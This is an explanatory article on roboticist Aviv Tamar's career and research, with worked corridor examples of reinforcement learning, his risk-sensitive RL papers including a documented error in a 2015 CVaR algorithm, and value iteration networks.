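# Aviv Tamar: Career and Research in Reinforcement Learning

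## Aviv Tamar's career and the basics of reinforcement learning

Aviv Tamar is an Israeli researcher in robotics and reinforcement learning (RL), the study of how machines can learn to act through trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. He has spent his career at the Technion, the Israel Institute of Technology in Haifa, apart from a postdoctoral period at the University of California, Berkeley. His papers cover risk in sequential decisions, neural networks that plan, and robots that must handle unfamiliar tasks. In a smaller number of papers, he applies RL to internet traffic and blockchains. On his homepage, Tamar says his long-term goal is to bring robots into human settings such as homes and hospitals. The two obstacles he names are getting machines to learn models of their surroundings that help with a task, and getting them to learn behavior from interaction in a safe and interpretable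 way.

### From student to associate professor

Tamar did his master's degree at the Technion under Ron Meir. He gives no date for it, but his list of papers, *Publications*, includes two from that collaboration, from 2011 and 2012. Both are about adding partial knowledge of an environment to algorithms that otherwise learn without a model of it.

His doctoral supervisor was Shie Mannor, a Technion professor who works on decisions under uncertainty. Mannor dates the doctorate from December 2011 to August 2015 and lists it as "Risk Aware Reinforcement Learning". The Technion's register of graduate theses, *PhD and MSc Theses*, gives the official title as "Risk-Sensitive and Efficient Reinforcement Learning Algorithms" and the year of graduation as 2015.

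From there Tamar went to Berkeley as a postdoc with Pieter Abbeel, whose group works on robot learning. His paper with Abbeel and others on neural networks that contain a planning algorithm won a best paper award at the NIPS machine learning conference in 2016.

Neither Tamar nor Mannor says when Tamar returned to the Technion as a faculty member. He had probably joined by 2018, because Tom Jurgenson began a doctorate in his research group that year, according to the group's page, *Current group members*. The year of Tamar's promotion to associate professor is also uncertain. The Technion called him "Dr." in May 2023 and "Prof." in a January 2025 news item (Technion, 2025). This only weakly suggests a promotion in between, because the Technion sometimes uses "Prof." for assistant professors too. His group's page listed him as an associate professor by March 2026.

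His present position takes some settling. On August 26, 2026 the Technion's *Aviv Tamar* entry on its research portal showed the rank "Assoc. Prof." together with the words "Former affiliation". Other evidence from the same summer points the other way:

- In June, Rimon, Shafer and colleagues (2026), in *More with LESS*, a paper on imaging soft objects by touch, gave Tamar's affiliation as the Technion.
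- In early July, the Technion's *Winter 25-26 AI & Robotics seminar* page had him as an associate professor and one of the organizers.
- Later in July, the Technion's *Academic staff* page for its control, robotics and machine learning lab had him as head of the lab.

All three are older than the portal entry, and university web pages become outdated. The Technion's own faculty directory, *Faculty members*, is newer. As of November 17, 2026, it included an associate professor with the interests "Reinforcement learning, robotics, deep learning". The Technion's *RLL*, the page of its Robot Learning Lab, lists Tamar's interests in exactly the same words. The match is based on that wording rather than a name, and the two pages give different offices, but it makes it likely that he is still an associate professor at the Technion. The portal doesn't explain its label, and none of these pages names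 another employer.

### Prizes, students and a textbook

As an assistant professor, Tamar held the Robert J. Shillman Career Advancement Chair. In 2023 he won the Krill Prize, which goes to at most ten researchers a year across the exact sciences, life sciences, medicine, agriculture and engineering. According to the Technion's *Congratulations to Dr. Aviv Tamar on winning the prestigious Krill Prize* (2023), Israeli universities nominate candidates, and a Wolf Foundation committee chooses among them based on excellence and the subject and importance of their research. The announcement highlighted his work on algorithms that let robots explore their surroundings on their own and so learn new tasks faster. Tamar was the fifth winner from his faculty in five years.

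Four of the alumni listed on his group's page earned doctorates. Jurgenson finished in 2023 with a thesis on neural networks for motion planning, which means finding a collision-free path for a robot, and went to Microsoft. Tal Daniel finished in 2024 and became a postdoc at Carnegie Mellon University. Orr Krupnik finished in 2025 and became an AI researcher at the company Hirundo. Roi Bar Zur also finished in 2025. He worked on blockchains, and his primary supervisor was Ittay Eyal, another Technion researcher. Two more doctoral students, Ev Zisselman and Zohar Rimon, were in the group in March 2026.

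Several of Tamar's master's students went on to doctorates: Dan Haramati at Brown University, Meital Bojan at IST Austria, and Ron Dorfman at the Technion. Dorfman then moved to Amazon. The Technion's register, *PhD and MSc Theses*, lists ten theses advised by Tamar up to 2024, nine of them master's theses, on subjects from robot data collection to network traffic routing.

Tamar has also written a textbook with Mannor and Yishay Mansour, a professor at Tel Aviv University and an early contributor to the theory of machine learning. It grew out of an advanced undergraduate course. Mannor, Mansour and Tamar (2022) posted a version, *Reinforcement Learning*, on the book's website and revised it until at least November 2024. Cambridge University Press (2026) then announced a 350-page edition, *Reinforcement Learning: Foundations*, with the hardback due on July 31, 2026. Tamar's own list still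 described the book as forthcoming in May, and whether it appeared on schedule is unconfirmed.

*Reinforcement Learning Foundations* (Mannor, Mansour and Tamar, 2026) has fourteen chapters, divided into two halves. The first covers planning, where the decision-maker knows the rules of its environment and only has to work out what to do. The second covers learning, where the decision-maker has to discover the rules, or at least their consequences, by acting. The same order works for a much shorter introduction.

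### Planning in a corridor of five cells

Imagine, as a simple example, a corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5. An agent (the program or robot that makes the choices) stands in one of the cells and can step left or right. If it steps left from cell 1, it hits the wall and stays put. Entering cell 5 gives a reward of 1 and ends the run. No other step gives a reward.

This is a small Markov decision process (MDP), a model of sequential choice made of states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. The states are the cells and the actions are the two steps. The transition probabilities give the chance of landing in each cell after a given step from a given cell. Here they are all 0 or 1 because every step succeeds. On a slippery floor where one step in five fails, the agent would move with probability 0.8 and stay in place with probability 0.2. The word "Markov" refers to the assumption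 that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there.

A policy is a rule that gives the action to take in each state, or a probability for each action. For example, "always step right" and "toss a coin in every cell" are both policies.

The return is the total reward from one run, with later rewards discounted. With a discount of 0.9, each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9. If r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on are the rewards from successive steps, the return is

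G = r₁ + 0.9 r₂ + 0.9² r₃ + …

An agent that starts in cell 4 and steps right gets its reward at once, so its return is 1. One that walks straight from cell 1 gets the reward on its fourth step, so its return is 0.9³, or 0.729. The discount makes a short route better than a long one here. Without it, an agent that wandered for an hour before reaching cell 5 would get the same return as one that walked straight there.

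A value function gives the expected return from each state under a given policy. For "always step right", the values of cells 4, 3, 2 and 1 are 1, 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729. For the coin-tosser they are about 0.71, 0.47, 0.34 and 0.27. These values can be calculated without simulating thousands of coin tosses, because the values of neighboring cells constrain each other. From cell 3 the coin-tosser moves to cell 4 or cell 2 with equal chance and earns nothing on the way, so the value of cell 3 is 0.9 times the average of 0.71 and 0.34, or about 0.47. Every cell has an equation like this, called a Bellman equation after the mathematician Richard Bellman, and solving them together gives the whole value function.

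That evaluates a policy somebody has already chosen. To find the best one, value iteration starts with a guess for every state, usually zero, and repeatedly updates each state from its successors:

new V(s) = the largest, over actions a, of [ r(s, a) + 0.9 × expected old V(s′) ]

Here r(s, a) is the expected reward for taking action a in state s, and s′ is the state that follows. Cell 5 ends the run, so its value stays at zero. In the corridor the updates go like this:

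| Iteration | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

In the first iteration only cell 4 changes, since it is the only cell from which a single step earns anything. In the second, cell 3 gets a value of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, because its neighbor is now worth 1. The effect of the reward spreads back one cell per iteration, so a corridor of 100 cells would need 99 iterations before cell 1 had a value above zero. In this corridor, a fifth iteration changes nothing, so the values are final. The best policy is to take the step from each cell that gives the largest value in the formula, which is always the step to the right.

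Reaching exact answers after a few iterations is particular to this example. On the slippery floor, a failed step leaves the agent in cell 4, so the cell's value depends on itself. That value goes 0.8, 0.944, 0.970 and approaches a limit of about 0.976 without reaching it. With a discount of 0.9, each iteration is still guaranteed to cut the largest error in any state to at most 0.9 of what it was, whatever the starting guess.

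### Learning without the map

Value iteration uses the transition probabilities and rewards in every update, but a robot in an unfamiliar kitchen has neither. It can estimate them from experience and plan with the estimates, which is model-based RL, or it can learn values or a policy without a model, which is model-free RL.

For learning values directly, the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) treats two approaches as fundamental, Monte Carlo methods and temporal-difference learning. A Monte Carlo method waits until a run ends and averages the returns that followed each state. Temporal-difference learning updates after every step, using its current estimate for the next state in place of the rest of the run. Its rule is

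V(s) ← V(s) + α [ r + 0.9 V(s′) − V(s) ]

where α sets how far each experience moves the estimate. Suppose α is 0.5, all estimates start at zero, and the first run goes from cell 4 to cell 5. The estimate for cell 4 rises to 0.5. If a second run goes through cells 3, 4 and 5, the step out of cell 3 earns nothing but leads to a cell with an estimate of 0.5, so the estimate for cell 3 becomes 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.225. A Monte Carlo method would have recorded a return of 0.9 for cell 3 from that same run. It gets the right number sooner in this tidy case. In a long and noisy task, though, a single return depends on everything that happened afterwards, and the step-by-step estimates can be much steadier, at the price of leaning on guesses that are wrong to begin with.

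Policy gradient methods adjust the policy directly. The policy is a formula with parameters, and these methods move the parameters in the direction that raises an objective, usually the expected return. In the corridor, one parameter, θ, is enough. The agent steps right with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)) in every cell. At θ = 0 this is the coin-tosser, and as θ grows the agent steps right more often.

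The agent must find which way to move θ without knowing how the corridor works. For each run, the standard estimate adds up how much a small increase in θ would raise the log-probability of each action the agent took, then multiplies the sum by the run's return. The average of this product over many runs approaches the true gradient. The transition probabilities do not appear in the calculation because they do not depend on θ, so the agent does not need to know them.

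At θ = 0, each step to the right adds 0.5 to the sum and each step to the left subtracts 0.5. Three runs from cell 1 show what happens:

- Four steps right give a sum of 2 and a return of 0.729, for a product of about 1.46.
- One bump into the left wall followed by four steps right gives a sum of 1.5 and a return of 0.656. The product is about 0.98.
- Five bumps and then four steps right give a sum of −0.5 and a return of 0.43, so the product is about −0.22 and this run pushes θ down.

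If the agent updated on the first run alone, with a step size of 0.1, θ would rise to about 0.146 and the chance of stepping right would rise from 50% to about 54%. The third run would have lowered θ slightly, making steps toward the right-hand goal less likely, because the agent reached the reward after stepping mostly left. Because single runs are this noisy, practical methods average over many runs and keep each update small.

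In exchange, the method scales. The policy can be a neural network with millions of parameters that takes in camera images, for which a table with one value per state would be far too large. The objective is usually expected return, but it can be any quantity whose gradient can be estimated from runs, including one that gives extra weight to the runs that go badly.

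## Doctoral research on risk and model error

Expected return can be a poor guide when losses matter more than gains. Suppose an agent must choose between two policies. Policy A returns 10 with 90% probability and −50 otherwise, while policy B always returns 3. A has the higher mean, 4 against 3, so it ranks higher under the standard RL objective. Choosing A makes sense for someone who will repeat the choice thousands of times and can absorb the losses, but it makes less sense if −50 represents a robot falling down the stairs.

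Most of Tamar's doctoral papers add a measure of risk to the objective. The most familiar measure is variance, the average squared distance from the mean. Nine of A's ten outcomes are 6 above its mean and one is 54 below, so its variance is (9 × 36 + 2,916)/10 = 324, while B's is zero. But variance also counts unusually high returns as risk. A policy C that returns 3 nine times and 63 once is never worse than B, yet its variance is also 324.

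Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average return over the worst fraction α of outcomes. With α at 20%, CVaR is the average of the worst two of the ten outcomes, which for A are −50 and 10. A related measure, value at risk (VaR), is only the return at the edge of the worst fraction.

| Policy | Mean | Variance | VaR at 20% | CVaR at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 324 | 10 | −20 |
| B | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
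| C | 9 | 324 | 3 | 3 |

VaR misses A's problem entirely. It would still be 10 if the loss were 5,000 instead of 50.

These measures describe randomness that remains even when the agent knows its environment perfectly. A separate danger is that the agent's model of the environment is wrong.

### Variance

*Policy Gradients with Variance Related Risk Criteria* (Tamar, Di Castro and Mannor, 2012), the earliest of the risk papers, is about finding policies with a high expected return and limited variance. It also covers the Sharpe ratio, a standard measure in finance that divides the expected return by the standard deviation of the return. Value iteration and similar methods do not work for such objectives. Mannor and John Tsitsiklis had already shown that the variance-limited problem is computationally intractable in general, even when the MDP is fully known.

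A small example in the paper shows part of the difficulty. An agent makes two choices, each worth 1 or −1. If it decides both in advance, its total is −2, 0 or 2, with no variance. To average 1, it has to randomize, which adds variance. The zero-variance policies are therefore isolated points, separated by policies with higher variance.

The paper uses a policy gradient to search only for a local optimum, a policy that no small change of parameters improves. Variance is the mean of the squared return minus the square of the mean return. The gradient of the first term can be estimated from simulated runs in the usual way, with the squared return in place of the return. The gradient of the second term is harder to estimate because it is a product of two averages, and a single run cannot give an unbiased estimate of that product. So the algorithm maintains running estimates of the mean and variance,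 and changes the policy slowly enough for these estimates to stay accurate. A penalty lowers the objective whenever the variance exceeds its limit. The method needs only complete runs, not the transition probabilities, and under technical conditions it converges to a local optimum of the penalized objective.

In a simulated investment problem, the policy trained on expected return alone took more risk and earned more than the one with a variance limit. The policy trained on the Sharpe ratio almost never bought the risky asset. According to the paper, this strong risk aversion may be a reason to prefer other measures.

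That algorithm tracks the variance from one starting state. Tamar, Di Castro and Mannor (2013), in *Policy Evaluation with Variance Related Risk Criteria in Markov Decision Processes*, estimate it for every state under a fixed policy. If r is the present reward and B′ is the return from the next state onward, the return from here is r + B′, and its square is r² + 2rB′ + B′². Taking expectations gives a recursion for the second moment M, the expected squared return:

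M(x) = r(x)² + 2 r(x) × expected V(x′) + expected M(x′)

Here V is the value function without discounting, x′ is the next state, and the variance is M − V². In the slippery corridor, a step succeeds with probability 0.8. If each step now gives a reward of −1, then from cell 4, V = −1 + 0.2V, so V = −1.25. Then M = 1 + 0.5 + 0.2M, so M = 1.875, and the variance is 1.875 − 1.5625 = 0.3125.

The recursion is linear in V and M together, unlike the corresponding equation for the variance, so temporal-difference learning can estimate V and M from simulated runs. This works even when there are too many states for a table and each estimate is a weighted sum of a few features of the state. The estimates converge to a unique solution, and the paper bounds their error. However, the estimated variance can be negative, as it was in the last two states of a 30-state chain, so the paper adds a version that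 constrains it to be positive.

The main test was a maze in which an agent steers a ball around obstacles while noise disturbs its speed. Tamar and colleagues used 3,000 runs to estimate the standard deviation of the return across the whole maze. Estimating it separately at each point took 500 runs per point, or 1,250,000 in total. The estimates showed that an area before the first turn was riskier than the point farthest from the target, which the value function alone could not reveal. They left open how to use such estimates to improve a policy.

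*Directly Estimating the Variance of the λ-Return Using Temporal-Difference Methods* (2018) later gave a more direct method, which treats the squared temporal-difference error as a reward and learns its expected total. In the corridor, the error is 0.25 after a successful step and −1 after a slip, so its average square is 0.25. Because a slip leads to another attempt, the expected total is 0.25 / 0.8, which is again 0.3125.

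### Robust MDPs

Variance does not protect an agent whose estimated transition probabilities are wrong. A robust MDP assumes only that the probabilities lie in a known set, such as a statistical confidence interval, and judges each policy by the worst case in that set. Its Bellman equation has a minimum inside the maximum:

V(x) = the largest, over actions a, of [ r(x, a) + 0.9 × the smallest expected V(x′) that the set allows ]

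In the corridor example with the original reward of 1 for reaching cell 5, if the chance of a successful step is somewhere between 0.7 and 0.9, the worst case is 0.7. The robust value of cell 4 then solves V = 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.3 × V, which gives about 0.959, compared with 0.976 when the probability is known to be 0.8.

Earlier methods solved this equation for small and medium-sized problems. In *Scaling Up Robust MDPs by Reinforcement Learning* (2013), Tamar, Xu and Mannor replaced the table of values with a weighted sum of features and learned the weights from sampled runs. A version with "function approximation" in the title appeared at ICML in 2014. The method uses RL to solve a planning problem, so it still needs the uncertainty set and the rewards as inputs.

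For a fixed policy, the weights converge to a unique solution, but only under a restrictive assumption. For every transition, 0.9 times the largest probability in the set must be smaller, by some margin, than the probability in the sampled runs. The corridor example does not satisfy this assumption, because the chance of staying in cell 4 could be 0.3, and 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 is more than the 0.2 in runs sampled at the nominal probability. If the assumption fails in even one state, the iteration can diverge.

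Transitions that end the run are exempt, so the method is better suited to problems where the only decision is when to stop. It was tested on such a problem, using an American put option, which gives its owner the right to sell an asset at a fixed price up to a deadline. The agent had to decide when to use the option. It estimated the chance of a price rise from limited data and planned for the worst value in the confidence interval. Averaged over 200 experiments, the robust policy earned more than the ordinary one in bad outcomes and less in good ones. The difference grew with the uncertainty.

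### CVaR and coherent risk

In *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling*, Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2014) showed that applying the usual policy-gradient formula to only the worst runs gives the wrong answer for CVaR, and that the error can be arbitrarily large. The formula has to account for how changing the policy also changes which runs count as the worst.

Their estimator sorts N simulated runs by return and finds the return at the edge of the worst fraction α. It then multiplies each bad run's usual gradient term by its return minus that threshold. Suppose ten runs match policy A's ten outcomes. With α at 20%, the threshold is 10. The run that returned −50 gets a weight of −60, so the update makes its actions less likely, and the second-worst run gets a weight of zero. The naive method would give that second run a weight of 10 and reinforce its actions just because they were less bad. Subtracting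 a constant from the return only reduces noise in ordinary policy gradients, but this estimator requires the subtraction, and the constant has to be the threshold.

Because the threshold is an estimate, the gradient is biased, but the bias shrinks at least as fast as 1/√N. If the number of runs per update keeps growing, even very slowly, the method converges to a local optimum. The proofs assume returns that vary continuously, unlike those of policy A, but according to the paper, adding a tiny amount of noise to the return fixes this.

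Tamar and colleagues tested the method on Tetris, awarding 1, 4, 8 and 16 points for clearing one to four lines at once. This scoring rewards letting the stack grow and waiting for a big clearance. They trained one policy on the average score and another on CVaR at 5%, using 1,000 games per update. The CVaR policy scored somewhat lower on average but did better in its worst games, largely because it avoided deep gaps between columns, which can earn many points but raise the stack.

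When α is very small, few runs contribute to each update. With α at 1% and 200 games, only two do. Importance sampling generates more of the rare bad runs and corrects for the extra sampling. It more than doubled the speed of convergence in that setting. Work on this problem continues with *Exponential Adaptive Smoothing and Importance Sampling for Optimization of the Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026), which presents a method that learns which scenarios to sample while improving the decision, though for CVaR optimization in general rather than for MDPs.

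CVaR belongs to a family called coherent risk measures, which obey four rules. Stated for returns, where a higher score is better, they are:

- A policy that does at least as well in every outcome scores at least as high.
- Adding a fixed amount to every outcome adds that amount to the score.
- Doubling every outcome doubles the score.
- Two risks taken together score at least the sum of their separate scores.

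Mean minus standard deviation breaks the first rule. It gives policy C a score of 9 − 18 = −9 and policy B a score of 3, although C never returns less than B. *Policy Gradient for Coherent Risk Measures* (2015), which Tamar wrote with Yinlam Chow, Mohammad Ghavamzadeh and Mannor, extends policy gradients to all coherent risk measures. A journal article by the same four followed in 2017. A common treatment is possible because every coherent measure is a worst-case mean, the lowest expected return that can result from changing the probabilities of the outcomes within certain limits. A gradient method can therefore simulate a batch of runs, find the worst weights the limits allow, and use them to weight each run's contribution.

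### Risk as robustness

For CVaR, the adversary may multiply the probability of any outcome by at most 1/α, as long as the probabilities still add up to 1. For policy A at 20%, the limit is a factor of 5. The adversary raises the probability of −50 from 0.1 to 0.5, leaving 0.5 for the outcomes of 10. The mean becomes 0.5 × (−50) + 0.5 × 10 = −20, which is A's CVaR.

Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015) extended this to MDPs in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*. Chow and co-author Marco Pavone were at Stanford University. In the paper, the adversary multiplies the transition probabilities at each step by factors whose product along any run cannot exceed 1/α. The expected return under the worst such changes equals the CVaR of the original return. An agent that uses CVaR to guard against bad luck therefore also guards against a certain amount of error in its model.

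The adversary has one budget for the whole run. In the corridor example, the agent is now in cell 4, each step costs 1, and there is no discounting. At the 20% level, the adversary can raise the chance of a slip on the first step from 0.2 to 1. This uses up the full factor of 5, so the agent slips at the normal rate after that. The expected return is −1 − 1.25 = −2.25, which is also the average over the worst 20% of runs, those that begin with a slip. In a robust MDP that allowed the same fivefold increase at every step, the agent would slip forever.

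The paper's second contribution was an algorithm. The usual Bellman equations fail for CVaR, as *On the Maximization of Long-Run Reward CVaR for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) also points out. Chow and colleagues therefore enlarged the state from x to a pair (x, y), where y is the current risk level, between 0 and 1. At y = 1 the agent cares about the ordinary mean, and near 0 it cares only about the worst case. The paper works with costs. In terms of rewards, its update is:

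new V(x, y) = the largest, over actions a, of [ r(x, a) + 0.9 × the smallest, over multipliers ξ, of the sum over x′ of P(x′ | x, a) ξ(x′) old V(x′, y ξ(x′)) ]

The multipliers can be at most 1/y, and the changed probabilities must add up to 1. Each multiplier also changes the next risk level. In the corridor, y starts at 0.2. The factor of 5 raises it to 1, after which the adversary can no longer change the probabilities.

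Since y can be any number between 0 and 1, a computer cannot store a value for each one. The algorithm stores values at selected levels of y and interpolates between them. The paper claimed that the error shrinks toward zero as the levels get closer together, and that a single calculation gives the best policy for every α.

The test was a grid of 3,312 states with 80 obstacles. Each move cost 1, hitting an obstacle cost 40 and ended the run, and 5% of moves went in a random direction. With 21 risk levels per state, the calculation took about two hours. To simulate a faulty map, Chow and colleagues then shifted each obstacle by one cell with probability 0.5 and ran each policy 400 times:

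| Policy | Average discounted cost of successful runs | Failed runs out of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost only | 18.137 | over 120 |
| CVaR at 11% | 18.878 | 5 |

For about 4% more cost on successful runs, the failure rate fell from over 30% to just over 1%.

### The error in the optimality claim

Hau, Delage and colleagues showed in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) that the algorithm does not always find the best policy. Tamar's *Publications* page directs readers to their paper. Ghavamzadeh, Tamar's co-author on coherent risk, also co-wrote this paper, and he and his colleagues thank Chow in it for comments that inspired the work.

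The paper's proof mistakenly treats the problem as having the same value whether the agent or the adversary moves first. In the true problem, the agent commits to a policy and the adversary then picks the changes that hurt it most, which is a maximum over policies of a minimum over multipliers. The update reverses this order for future actions by letting the agent choose its next action after the adversary has set the next risk level. Moving second can only help the agent, so the calculated value can be too high but never too low.

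Hau and colleagues give a one-step counterexample, with α at 50%. The agent starts in state 1 or state 2 with equal probability. In state 2 it simply receives 10. In state 1 it can take a safe 0 or a gamble that pays −50 with probability 0.4 and 100 with probability 0.6. The adversary can change the probability of starting in state 1 to anything from 0 to 1, and uses whatever budget remains against the gamble. The expected returns at three of its choices are:

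| Changed probability of state 1 | Gamble | Safe choice | Better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −14 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 40 | 0 | 40 |

The worst case is −14 for an agent that commits to the gamble and 0 for one that commits to the safe choice, so the best achievable CVaR is 0. The algorithm instead takes the lowest number in the last column and returns 4, which no policy achieves. It can also return the wrong policy, because the gamble and the safe choice tie at the adversary's choice of 0.6. If the algorithm picks the gamble, the CVaR is −14. Using more risk levels does not close the gap, because interpolation does not cause it.

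Much of the 2015 paper is still correct. The equivalence between CVaR and a worst-case mean holds, and the enlarged state still gives the right CVaR for a fixed policy. Hau and colleagues suspect that this is why the error went unnoticed. Value iteration still converges, though possibly to a value that is too high. The grid results come from direct simulation, so they are still a valid comparison of two policies, but they can't show that the CVaR policy was the best available. *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling* does not use the faulty step, and it claims no more than a local optimum for its sampling method.

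Other researchers had built on the algorithm by then. Tamar also co-wrote a 2019 paper, led by Margaret Chapman, that applied it to the safety of physical systems. Hau and colleagues list that paper among those affected, but also credit it with hinting at the problem.

### What works instead

One sound alternative is older than the faulty algorithm. Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott showed in 2011 that the agent can keep track of the reward it has collected so far instead of a risk level. This relies on another formula for CVaR:

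CVaR = the largest, over numbers w, of [ w − (1/α) × expected shortfall of the return below w ]

For policy A at 20%, the best w is 10. The return falls short of 10 by 60 with probability 0.1, so the formula gives 10 − 5 × 6 = −20. The agent maximizes over w and over policies, and can do so in either order. For each w, the problem is an ordinary MDP with the collected reward added to the state. The drawback is computational, because collected reward can range widely, whereas a risk level always lies between 0 and 1. This difference made the faulty method look attractive.

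Changing the risk measure is another option. Hau and colleagues prove that adding risk levels to the state does work for VaR, whose formula has a maximum where CVaR's has a minimum. But VaR ignores how bad the worst outcomes are.

*Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Risk Measures* (2020) applies a risk measure at every step, so a Bellman equation holds by construction. This approach can be far more cautious than taking the CVaR of the whole return. In the corridor, the worst 20% of outcomes at each step are all slips, so an agent that applied CVaR this way would calculate that it never reaches cell 5.

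More recently, *Efficient Algorithms for Mitigating Uncertainty and Risk in Reinforcement Learning* (Su, 2025) uses entropic risk, which averages an exponential of the return so that large losses weigh heavily. The exponential turns a sum of rewards into a product, which a Bellman equation can handle one step at a time. Entropic value at risk (EVaR), a coherent measure, is a maximum over entropic risks of different strengths, so the calculation again avoids swapping a maximum with a minimum. For undiscounted problems, Su proves that some optimal policy for EVaR depends only on the current state. Su also gives a Q-learning method, which learns the values of actions without a model, and proves that it converges to the optimal values. However, EVaR is stricter than CVaR at the same level, so the best policy under one measure need not be the best under the other. For policy A at 20%, EVaR is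 about −42, while CVaR is −20.

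## Berkeley research on planning networks and constrained learning

At Berkeley, Tamar turned from the objective to the policy. By 2016, researchers had trained neural networks to play Atari games and control robots directly from images. Most of these were convolutional neural networks (CNNs), the standard design for image recognition, which slide small filters across an image. They map each image to an action with no explicit planning step, so Tamar and his co-authors call such policies reactive.

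*Value Iteration Networks* (2016), which Tamar wrote with Yi Wu, Garrett Thomas, Sergey Levine and Abbeel, showed a weakness of this approach. The team trained networks to find their way across grid maps with randomly placed obstacles, then tested them on new maps. Reactive networks learned the training maps easily but often failed on the new ones. Given enough examples, a reactive network could in principle learn the right action for every map, but collecting that much data is often impractical. The team's alternative, the value iteration network (VIN), has an approximate form of value iteration built into its layers.

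### How the network plans

On the grid maps, the input is the agent's position and an image of the obstacles and the goal. The network then goes through six steps:

1. A small CNN turns the image into a reward map, with one number per cell.
2. A convolution carries out the one-step update. For each action, a 3×3 filter takes a weighted sum of the rewards and current values in and around each cell. This gives one map, or channel, per action.
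3. In each cell, the network keeps the highest number across the channels. These numbers form the new value map.
4. The value map and the reward map go back into step 2, with the same filters, for K rounds in total.
5. An attention step selects the action values for the agent's own cell.
6. A final layer converts them into a probability for each action.

The filter weights correspond to discounted transition probabilities, and the maximum over channels corresponds to the maximum over actions. In the five-cell corridor, suppose the reward map has a 1 in cell 5 and zeros elsewhere, and the filter for "right" adds the next cell's reward to 0.9 times that cell's value. For cells 1 to 4, the first two rounds match ordinary value iteration, but in the third, the value of cell 4 rises to 1.81. The network applies the same filter everywhere, so it cannot end the run at cell 5. It therefore counts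 a second visit to the goal, but the best step is still to the right.

The network learns its rewards and filter weights from errors in the final action, which training traces back through all K rounds. For the main tests, Tamar and colleagues trained the network to imitate shortest paths on 5,000 random maps, with seven paths per map. The learned reward map was very negative at obstacles, very positive at the goal and slightly negative elsewhere. The filters cannot represent a wall that blocks movement in one particular place, so the network learned to penalize walls instead.

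K limits how far ahead the network can plan. In the corridor, cell 1 is four steps from the goal, and its value stayed at zero until the fourth iteration. With K = 3, the goal would not affect the choice in that cell. In general, a goal L steps away needs at least L iterations. Tamar and colleagues set K to 10, 20 and 36 for maps 8, 16 and 28 cells wide. They also tried planning first on a half-resolution copy of the map. On the largest maps, this let them reduce K to 16 and raised the success rate from 97% to 98.1%.

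### Tests on grids, Mars images and Wikipedia

The grid-world test compared the VIN with two reactive networks: a five-layer CNN inspired by an Atari-playing network, and a fully convolutional network, a design for labeling every pixel of an image. A run succeeded if it reached the goal without hitting an obstacle.

| Map size | VIN | CNN | Fully convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8×8 | 99.6% | 97.9% | 97.3% |
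| 16×16 | 99.3% | 87.6% | 88.3% |
| 28×28 | 97% | 74.2% | 76.6% |

On the largest maps, the fully convolutional network predicted individual steps slightly better than the VIN, with an error rate of 9% against 11%, but its errors were more damaging. Several routes across a grid can be equally short, so a step that differs from the demonstration may do no harm, but a single step into an obstacle makes the whole run fail.

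To test whether the VIN's advantage came simply from having more layers, Tamar and colleagues gave each of the K rounds its own filters. On 16×16 maps, success fell from 99.3% to 95.6%, and with a fifth of the training data it fell from 98.2% to 91.9%. Repeating the same computation therefore helped, especially when data was scarce. But even the version with separate filters beat the CNN, so repetition explains only part of the gain.

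The VIN could also learn by trial and error, starting with nearby goals and moving on to distant ones. Trained this way, it solved 82.5% of new 16×16 maps, compared with 33.1% for a CNN trained for twice as many iterations.

Three further tests moved away from clean grid maps:

- **Mars terrain.** The network planned routes from overhead images, avoiding slopes of 10 degrees or more, without seeing any elevation data. It succeeded 84.8% of the time. A conventional planner reached 90.3% using an obstacle detector trained on the true slopes.
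- **Continuous control.** The task was to push a particle around obstacles to a goal. The VIN planned on a coarse grid, and further layers used the nearby values to choose the forces. On new maps the particle ended an average of 0.35 from the goal, against 0.59 with a CNN. On the training maps the gap was smaller, 0.30 against 0.39. The VIN had a head start, because its filters began with weights suited to movement on a grid.
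- **Web navigation.** The network followed links on a children's version of Wikipedia toward a page described by a short query. It planned on a simplified graph with under 3% of the site's pages. Starting from the root page, it completed 1,030 of 2,000 searches, against 1,025 for a reactive network. From random pages it completed 346 of 4,000, against 304.

The web results are the weakest evidence for the method. The two networks performed almost equally on searches starting from the root, and both failed on more than 90% of the harder searches.

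### Award and reviews

NIPS (2016) published six anonymous reviews of the paper, which it gave a best paper award. Reviewers praised the link between value iteration and convolution as novel and elegant. One objected to the phrase "learns to plan", because the planning procedure is fixed and training only finds a model with which that procedure gives useful results. This objection fairly describes the six steps above, in which the designers chose the repeated update and the value of K.

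Another reviewer pointed out that the designers had to know a lot in advance, including suitable states, a form for the rewards and an attention rule. The reviewer thought someone who knew all that could probably build an approximate model and solve it with a traditional planner. The reviewer also thought the method's reliance on local transitions that are the same in every state restricted it to a fairly narrow class of problems.

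Third, the reviewer asked for a comparison with a network that learns a model of the environment and then runs value iteration on it. After the authors replied, the reviewer accepted that this comparison was less simple than it had seemed and dropped the request, but still thought the paper was too dismissive of model-based RL.

The conference, now called NeurIPS, also gives a Test of Time award to papers from ten years earlier. The 2025 award went to a 2015 paper on object detection (NeurIPS, 2025), so papers from 2016 were due for consideration in 2026. Whether *Value Iteration Networks* won is unconfirmed.

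### Criticism and successors

VINs were hard to train. Lee, Parisotto and colleagues (2018) found in *Gated Path Planning Networks* that performance often fluctuated during training and depended on the random starting weights. They replaced the VIN's maximum over channels with a long short-term memory (LSTM) unit, a standard component with learned gates that control what a network keeps from one round to the next. In 15×15 mazes with moves in four directions, the gated network found a shortest path from 99.2% of positions, compared with 93.9% for the VIN.

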